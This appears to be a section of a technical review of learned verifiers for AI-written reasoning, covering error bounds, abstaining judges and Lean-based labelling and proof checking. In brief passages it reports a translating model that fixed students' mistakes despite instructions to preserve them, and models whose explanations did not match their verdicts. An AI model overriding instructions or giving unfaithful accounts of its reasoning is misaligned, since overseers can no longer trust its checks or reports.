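Nearly all of these results assume that some candidate in H is always right. If H consisted of four leading language models and one of them were always right, about 440 labelled traces would be enough to pick a model with an error rate of at most 1%. But the four commercial models tested on LeanPRM-Bench all accepted the same unfinished proof, so none of them is always right. Requiring all four to accept a proof would still let that one through.

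Without the assumption, the guarantee is weaker and requires more traces. The learner can still find a verifier whose error rate is at most ε above the best candidate's, using about (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) traces. With a million candidates and ε = 0.01, it needs about 350,000 traces. If the best candidate errs on 10% of traces, the guarantee is an error rate of at most 11%.

The guarantee also requires new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems, even when it covers every possible trace, so a verifier trained on school exercises has no guarantee on research questions. The 1% of exceptions could all be hard problems, where people most need the help.

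The verifier also has to reject valid steps that the gold standard omits. For example, subtracting 3 from both sides of 2x + 6 = 10 is valid, but the verifier has to reject it because neither gold-standard trace begins that way. In mathematics, it would have to reject a valid proof because the method was new. An open problem has no gold-standard proofs at all. The tree is also impractical for prose, because if a step is 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps at every point.

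The formulas are even less practical for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues' way of counting gives a network with *N* parameters of 32 bits each at most 2³²ᴺ possible settings, so ln|H| is at most about 22*N*. For a network with a billion parameters and an error rate of 1%, the logarithmic bound requires 2.2 trillion labelled traces. PRM800K, the large collection of human step labels, has 75,000 solutions. Where the bound is linear in |H|, the required number of examples has almost ten billion digits.

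These worst-case bounds give no information about a network trained on less data than they require, and networks often perform well with far less. But once training is over, the network is a single fixed verifier, so its developers can measure its error rate on fresh examples without assuming anything about how it learned or whether a perfect verifier exists.

### Thirty thousand wrong solutions

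Suppose a verifier receives *n* wrong solutions, drawn independently from the kind it will face in use, and rejects them all. If its false acceptance rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *f* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a verifier correctly rejects 100 wrong solutions out of 100, the test shows only that its rate of accepting wrong solutions is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 wrong solutions, all rejected. If the verifier accepts one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of wrong solutions tested, and the test needs about 47,000.

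Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 200 answers in Hard2Verify. At that pace, labelling 30,000 answers would take one person 75,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work, and only wrong answers would count towards the total. A less strict target, a false acceptance rate of 0.0005, would take about 6,000 wrong solutions to establish. In the earlier example, where one solution in 100 is correct, that rate would make 95% of acceptances correct.

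The solutions have to be independent. A thousand attempts at each of 30 problems are not, because one misunderstanding of a problem could affect a thousand verdicts. The result also stops applying once a model trains against the verifier, because the model's later mistakes come from a different population from the one in the test.

### Verifiers that abstain

A verifier can lower its error rate by giving fewer verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a judge that compares two answers and abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, leaving the comparison to a stronger model. They set the threshold using 500 comparisons labelled by people. They began with a very strict threshold, calculated an upper limit on how often the judge's remaining verdicts would disagree with people, and relaxed the threshold as long as that limit stayed within the target.

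In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers instead accepted every GPT-4 verdict with a stated probability of at least 0.9, GPT-4 judged 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42% of the splits. *SCOPE* and a judge for mental-health conversations, both from 2026, use related methods to limit errors among the verdicts a judge gives rather than withholds.

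*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to factual answers. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it abstains. The confidence thresholds come from an exact version of the calculation above that also allows for errors. To support a 5% error limit with 95% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 59 verdicts with no errors, or at least 93 with one.

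The judges gave verdicts on far fewer answers when the error limit was stricter. With a 20% limit, they gave verdicts on between 14% and 100% of answers, depending on the model and the questions. With a 5% limit, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21%, and in about 70% of the combinations of model and question set, the share was 2% or less. These judges had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so a stronger model should be able to judge more answers. On one set of questions with the 20% limit, searching the web raised the share of answers one judge gave verdicts on from 7% to 82%.

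The limit applies to the error rate across all verdicts, not to false acceptances separately. If 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an error rate of 5% and meets the target, although its false acceptance rate is 100%. Controlling false acceptances requires a limit on those alone. The formal guarantee covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the one with the most verdicts, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair met the limit by chance. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version that corrects for this. The "correct" labels in their main results came from another small language model, which compared each answer with a reference, so the guarantee is strictly about agreement with that model.

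### Stopping an agent early

A verifier that scores an AI agent's work after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during a long run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, limit the chance that the verifier ever stops a run that would have succeeded. After each step, they estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. They record the highest value this ratio reaches in each of a set of successful runs, then set the alarm threshold high enough that few successful runs would reach it.

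The limit on false alarms was set at 40% for questions from HotpotQA. The unadjusted verifier caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones, while the new method caught 78% and stopped 31%. Recalibrating the scores, which Vera's developers had also done, didn't reliably keep false alarms within the limit. The new method limits false rejections, but swapping the roles of successful and failing runs would make it limit false acceptances instead. Either way, it needs enough labelled runs, and the minimum follows from the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule.

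### Measuring a model with a faulty verifier

Sometimes the aim is to show that a model's overall failure rate is low, without vouching for any particular answer. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a large set of answers judged by a language model and a small set also labelled by people. If the judge has a false acceptance rate *f* and a false rejection rate *r*, and the model fails at rate *R*, the judge rejects a share

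$$r + (1 - f - r)R$$

of the answers. The small set gives estimates of *f* and *r*, so it's possible to solve for *R*. The test then demands a safety margin to allow for errors in those estimates.

Suppose we want to certify with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 25% of the time, using 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them "wrong". If *f* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, the estimated failure rate must be below 17.2%. With the human labels alone, the cut-off would be 17.9%, so this judge makes certification slightly harder. A better judge, with *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, raises the cut-off to 20.3%. With either judge, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, so another 10,000 verdicts would hardly help.

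### Errors in the labels

All these measurements assume the labels are correct. If one in 200 of the solutions that experts labelled wrong is actually correct, a perfect verifier will accept about 150 of the 30,000 solutions labelled wrong in the test, and its false acceptance rate will appear to be 0.5%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore requires that fewer than one in 10,000 of these labels be mistaken.

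Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs from IMO-GradingBench that experts had marked as correct but GPT-5, using their method, had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts missed in nine of the proofs and a minor fault in another nine. Its objections to the other two were nonsense. Subjective tasks may have no single correct answer to measure against. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, combining their ratings into one label often makes a language-model judge appear to match or surpass people.

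## Can a proof checker be used to improve a learned verifier?

A proof checker can supply labels for training a learned verifier and check parts of an argument while the verifier is in use. Both uses have helped verifiers judge mathematical proofs better. But a model or a person still has to decide whether the formal text matches the prose, and there is little evidence that either use helps outside mathematics and logic puzzles.

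### Labels from Lean

Step labels from people are expensive, and labels from sampled continuations depend on whether another model can finish the problem. *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, takes its labels from Lean instead. A model receives a theorem and proves it in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean command that carries it out. Here is a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t, with the prose shortened:

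| Prose | Lean |
|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0. | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1. | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| So t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives the result. | `linarith [h1]` |

Lean accepts all four commands, so all four sentences get the label "correct". The verifier trains on the sentences and never sees the Lean.

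The model that writes the proofs, usually Claude Sonnet 5, gets one attempt and no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would repair the mistakes that the researchers want as examples. They don't ask for wrong proofs, but many of the theorems are hard enough that the model writes them anyway. In one case the model has to find a number with a certain property above any given bound N. It proposes 1, then has to show that 1 is greater than N. Lean rejects that step, and the step and everything after it get the label "incorrect".

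A correct sentence can also come with a faulty command. One proof uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its Lean line cites the fact in a form that the library doesn't accept. A second model therefore reads Lean's error message. If only the syntax is wrong, this model may try once to repair the command without changing the mathematics. Otherwise it classifies the failure, for example as a missing case or a misapplied lemma. The researchers keep a failed proof only if its first failure is classified as mathematical. They also discard proofs whose prose and Lean describe different mathematics.

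The final dataset, built from about 17,800 theorems, has 10,634 labelled proofs, none of them labelled by hand. The proofs contain 152,005 steps in total, and 4,264 of the proofs have an error.

### Training the verifier

The verifier is a small Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. For a proof that contains both correct and incorrect steps, its reward is

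$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V$$

where *R*c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, *R*i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and *V* is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawless proof, a single false alarm reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the verifier flags only the sixth. Then *R*c = 1, *R*i = 1/2 and the verdict is right, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Labelling every step correct would give a reward of 0, and labelling every step incorrect would give 0.3. Flagging steps 4 to 6 would give 0.825, so in this proof, starting one step too early reduces the reward less than starting one step too late.

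The researchers compared four versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The three trained versions had the same number of updates. PRMBench also tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
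| Human labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Lean's labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

Training the verifier on Lean's labels produced better results than training it on human labels on four of the five tests. The gains of more than nine points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are the most convincing, because people graded the proofs in those tests. Training the model to solve problems raised its success rate on held-out problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't make it a better verifier.

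The version trained on human labels scored eight points higher on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lean and ProcessBench also have different conventions for labelling errors. Lean rejects a true step that lacks justification, while ProcessBench counts the missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. In a longer training run, the number of alarms raised before the first error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 at an early checkpoint to 379 at a late one. The researchers think the difference in conventions explains most of the eight-point lead, but they haven't tested this directly.

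The Lean-trained verifier is still weak. Its two error rates on IMO-GradingBench add up to 67%, compared with 29% for Claude Fable 5.1. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, while a random choice would have been correct 32.4% of the time. Doubling the model's size to 8 billion parameters barely changed its score on LeanPRM-Bench.

The cause of the gains is also uncertain. PRM800K contains solutions that end in an answer, whereas Lean's labels came with proofs, so some of the gains may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. The comparison didn't include a verifier trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which would have separated the two effects.

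### What Lean's rejection is worth

If Lean accepts a step, the formal version of that step is valid, but if Lean rejects it, either the mathematics or the way the command was written may be at fault. The "incorrect" labels should therefore be less reliable than the "correct" ones, and two audits by Claude Opus 5 found that they were.

In the first audit, Opus 5 read proofs from the collection before the final filtering, without seeing their labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. In the second audit, it checked individual flagged steps. It judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound in the classes about formalisation, such as misapplied lemmas, so the researchers removed those classes. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, which they kept, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. If that rate held throughout the training set, about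 1,800 of the 4,094 proofs labelled incorrect would teach the verifier to reject a sound step.

Among these labels, the "incorrect" ones are harder to trust, the reverse of the automatic labels in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Combining the methods might help, by keeping a proof's "incorrect" label only if a model reading the prose alone found a fault in the same step. Zhang and colleagues used a similar filter to improve labels from sampled continuations.

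Errors in Lean's labels are also unlikely to be random. A long argument squeezed into one step is harder to write as a working Lean command, whether or not it is sound. This may be why Lean rejected the pairing step in the proof about 1,985 numbers, even though its prose looks sound. A verifier from the longer training run also flagged that step, and *LeanPRM* counts this as a success, but the verifier may have learned which steps tend to fail in Lean rather than which steps are wrong. The same verifier accepted a false algebraic identity elsewhere that all four commercial models caught.

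A verifier could also have guessed well by recognising which source a theorem came from, because three-quarters of the proofs from one large source were wrong, while 94% of those from another were right. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer kind of proof from each source during training until right and wrong proofs from that source were equally common.

Even accurate labels wouldn't ensure that the verifier's written reasoning is good, because the reward depends only on its labels and verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models so that a simple classifier could decode a checker's verdict from the models' internal states. The classifier reached 100% accuracy with Lean as the checker. In a similar experiment with code, it reached 98.6%, but the models wrote fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms. The models were far smaller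 than current ones, but the result is a reason to test a verifier's explanations separately from its verdicts.

### Checking single steps

Lean can also help while a verifier is judging a proof. Giving Lean the whole theorem isn't enough, because a model may prove the theorem in a different way from the proof being judged. If that proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a Lean proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't test either step.

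FaithSieve, the system that Wang and colleagues built to find the first error in a proof, therefore checks small pieces:

1. A language model splits each step into single inferences, with instructions not to fix any mistakes. For each inference it records the known facts and the goal, before and after.
2. It rates how suspicious each inference looks. The system then examines the earliest suspicious one and up to six before it.
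3. A model turns each of these into an explicit claim. If the proof splits into odd and even cases, for example, the claim might be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. A model translates the claim into Lean, and a semantic checker, also a model, scores how faithful the translation is.
5. If the score is high enough, another model tries to prove the claim in Lean, or to refute it if it looks wrong.
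6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs the evidence and decides.

One incorrect proof gave x² + 7 as the sum of the squares of x² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. At x = 1, x² + 7 is 8, but the sum of the squares is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The system translated the claimed identity into Lean with the same four polynomials, and Lean verified that it was false.

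The faithfulness score in step 4 is

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}$$

where each part lies between 0 and 1. The last part covers errors such as proving the converse of the claim. A translation that kept the conclusion but lost half the premises might get 0.5, 1 and 0.8, which gives 0.57. If Lean finds no proof within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive and doesn't count against the step.

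With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the system gave the exact right answer on 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, up from 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Without formal checks | 73.4% |
| Without the faithfulness requirement | 70.9% |
| Judging whole steps instead of single inferences | 60.9% |

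Lean evidence without a strict test of whether the translation was faithful was worse than no Lean evidence. But the test is poor at catching bad translations. When two experts reviewed 135 translations, they found that the test had accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Some were trivial statements, which are easy to prove and don't support the original claim. It's hard to see how a test that misses so many bad translations could account for a difference of ten percentage points, so the size of that effect needs confirmation on other proofs.

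The full system got 32 more olympiad proofs exactly right than direct judging did. Nineteen of these came from fewer false rejections, as the false rejection rate fell from 21.6% to 9.2%. The other 13 came from correctly identifying the first error in more of the wrong proofs. But the system still accepted eight of 197 wrong proofs, as many as GPT-5.4 did alone. On a second set, from university textbooks, false acceptances rose from four to six out of 70. So in this study the system rejected fewer correct proofs and located errors more accurately, but it was no better at catching wrong proofs.

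The system used about 137 times as many tokens as a single direct judgement by GPT-5.4. Using those tokens to repeat the direct judgement wouldn't have had the same effect. On 200 shorter reasoning problems with a smaller model, the full system was exactly right 61% of the time, while a vote among 241 direct judgements, which used as many tokens, was exactly right 51% of the time. On 90 of the problems, all 241 judgements were identical.

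### Letting the author check the translation

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for a university linear algebra course. The student types a proof or uploads a photograph of one. A language model translates each assertion into a Lean statement, and another tries to prove it. The system then translates the Lean statements back into English without using the student's text, and the student checks whether each translation matches the original step.

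Twenty-three students wrote 137 proofs during the study sessions. The experts judged 56 to be fully correct, 57 to contain at least one wrong step, and 24 to be incomplete but correct in every step. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. It rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof.

Many of the false rejections came from valid steps that the proving model couldn't prove. The researchers had chosen a fast model so that students wouldn't have to wait, and had given it a library of small lemmas for the expected solutions. The library was little help when a student took an unusual approach. Other students introduced matrices without stating their dimensions, as people often do, and the system treated the matrices as ordinary numbers.

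The system rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, or about 4%. The proofs averaged more than eight steps, so even a small error rate per step affected many of them.

The translation was unfaithful for 2% of correct steps but 19% of wrong ones. In 12 cases the cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose that made it impossible to multiply two matrices. Lean can't process such a statement, so the translating model kept revising it until Lean accepted it, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. This removed the student's mistake before the check began, so the verifier couldn't catch it.

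The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations, while the semantic checker in FaithSieve caught only 35%. These results come from different materials and small samples, but a person who knows what a sentence was supposed to mean has an obvious advantage, and there is no such person to consult when an AI system wrote the proof.

### Steps that a program can check

The translation gets easier if the reasoning model writes its steps in a partly formal format to begin with. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this on logic puzzles. Beside each piece of prose, the model fills in a short record. In a simple puzzle it might be:

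- Step: s1
- Uses: h1 (Anne is kind), h2 (kind people are generous)
- Rule: modus ponens
- Conclusion: Anne is generous

The conclusion is in logical notation. A program turns the record into a small problem of deriving the conclusion from h1 and h2 and gives it to an automatic prover, so the model never has to write a formal proof. The model's reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the correct format.

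The researchers had first asked the model for complete Lean proofs, with the same rewards. It earned the full reward on only 13.8% of one set of puzzles and 4.4% of a harder set. A model of this size rarely writes Lean that compiles. When its Lean did compile, the proof was typically a single command calling Lean's automatic simplifier and had little connection to the prose. As a result, the model could earn rewards for almost nothing except right answers.

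| Reward | Right answer | Right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| Structured steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

These results are for the easier set. On the harder set, structured steps raised the last figure from 11.9% to 56.1%. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid, so the size of the measured gain depends on a learned verifier's judgments.

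A solution can contain bad reasoning even if all its records pass, because the prose may include claims that the records leave out. The puzzles also came with their premises already in formal notation. With a news article or a contract, someone would first have to produce formal premises from the text, which is much of the difficulty.

### When Lean decides the reward

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) uses Lean to train a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into Lean, check the translation and look for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every attempt with that answer gets a reward. If it accepts none, the candidate gets a slight penalty, and the other answers get small rewards or penalties according to how common they are.

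On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers this process accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Roughly one in six accepted answers was therefore wrong despite a valid Lean proof. The researchers attribute these errors to the translation and the check on it, not to Lean. The process also accepted fewer of the right answers than the judge did, 88.0% compared with 96.1%.

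The resulting models did about as well as those trained with an answer key. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% across nine benchmarks with either method, and 41.6% with rewards from the language-model judge.

### What remains learned

All these systems still depend on learned parts, but in different places:

| System | Who translates into formal language? | Who checks the match? | What gives the verdict? |
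|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM | A model, in training only | A model, in training only | The learned verifier |
| FaithSieve | A model | A model | A model, with evidence from Lean |
| LeanSide | A model | The student | Lean |
| Structured steps | The reasoning model, from formal premises | Nobody | An automatic prover |
| JURY-RL | A model | A model | Lean, on the final answer |

LeanPRM's verifier uses little compute and can assess any proof written in prose, but its acceptance doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. When Lean checks the proof instead, the guarantee covers only the formal text. A valid argument fails if a model can't translate it into Lean or prove it there, and a bad translation can still allow a wrong argument to pass.

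LeanSide's balance seems reasonable for teaching, since a student can question a false rejection. When a verifier screens a long queue of AI-written proofs, there is no student to question its rejections, and its users would lose many correct proofs. FaithSieve avoids some of these losses by treating a failed Lean proof as inconclusive, but a model then has to judge the uncertain cases.

### Subjects without a checker

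*LeanPRM* suggests that verifiers trained this way might extend beyond mathematics, to arguments that a machine can check only in part. It proposes test suites and scientific simulators as other sources of labels, but tests none of this.

The closest evidence is from *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), which describes process verifiers trained on formal logic and theorem proving, with step labels from formal tools. On average, these verifiers did better than the baselines on reasoning benchmarks in ordinary language, which shows that some skill transfers from formal to informal text. But the benchmarks included informal versions of logic and mathematics, where a step is right or wrong for much the same reasons as in a formal proof.

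JURY-RL's models also improved at tasks outside mathematics, though they were solving problems, not judging solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming benchmark rose from 4.6% to 14.7% after training on mathematics alone. However, a version that gave random rewards whenever Lean found no proof reached 22.0%, so the improvement can't be credited to Lean's accuracy.

Existing verifiers can transfer badly even to tasks close to those they were built for. Wang and colleagues tested three public process verifiers, all built for mathematics, on 200 problems about arithmetic, shuffled objects and matching brackets. The verifiers were exactly right on 56.5%, 14.0% and 9.5% of the problems, while an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model was exactly right on 51.0%. The researchers had set the acceptance thresholds using school arithmetic, which may explain part of the failure.

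Some skills that a verifier learns from Lean's labels would be useful in any subject. Noticing an unfinished argument or a missing case, for example, is as valuable in a legal opinion as in algebra. The longer-trained LeanPRM verifier flagged the proof that stopped before its conclusion, though all four commercial models had accepted it.

Training on Lean's labels could also make a verifier too strict, because it learns to reject any step that doesn't strictly follow from what came before. "Nathan went to sleep, so he is at home" doesn't strictly follow, but it's a sensible conclusion until we learn that he is staying at a hotel. A verifier that applied Lean's standard to everyday reasoning would reject most of it, and the early alarms on ProcessBench may be a mild form of this. Lean proofs also wouldn't train a verifier to judge whether a premise is true, because their premises are given.

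Sometimes a program can check only part of an argument. In a holiday plan, for example, it can label the steps that add up costs or compare train times, but not the conclusion that the week will be relaxing. Training on those labels can make a verifier better at arithmetic and timetables, but the labels can't show whether it has become better at judging that conclusion.
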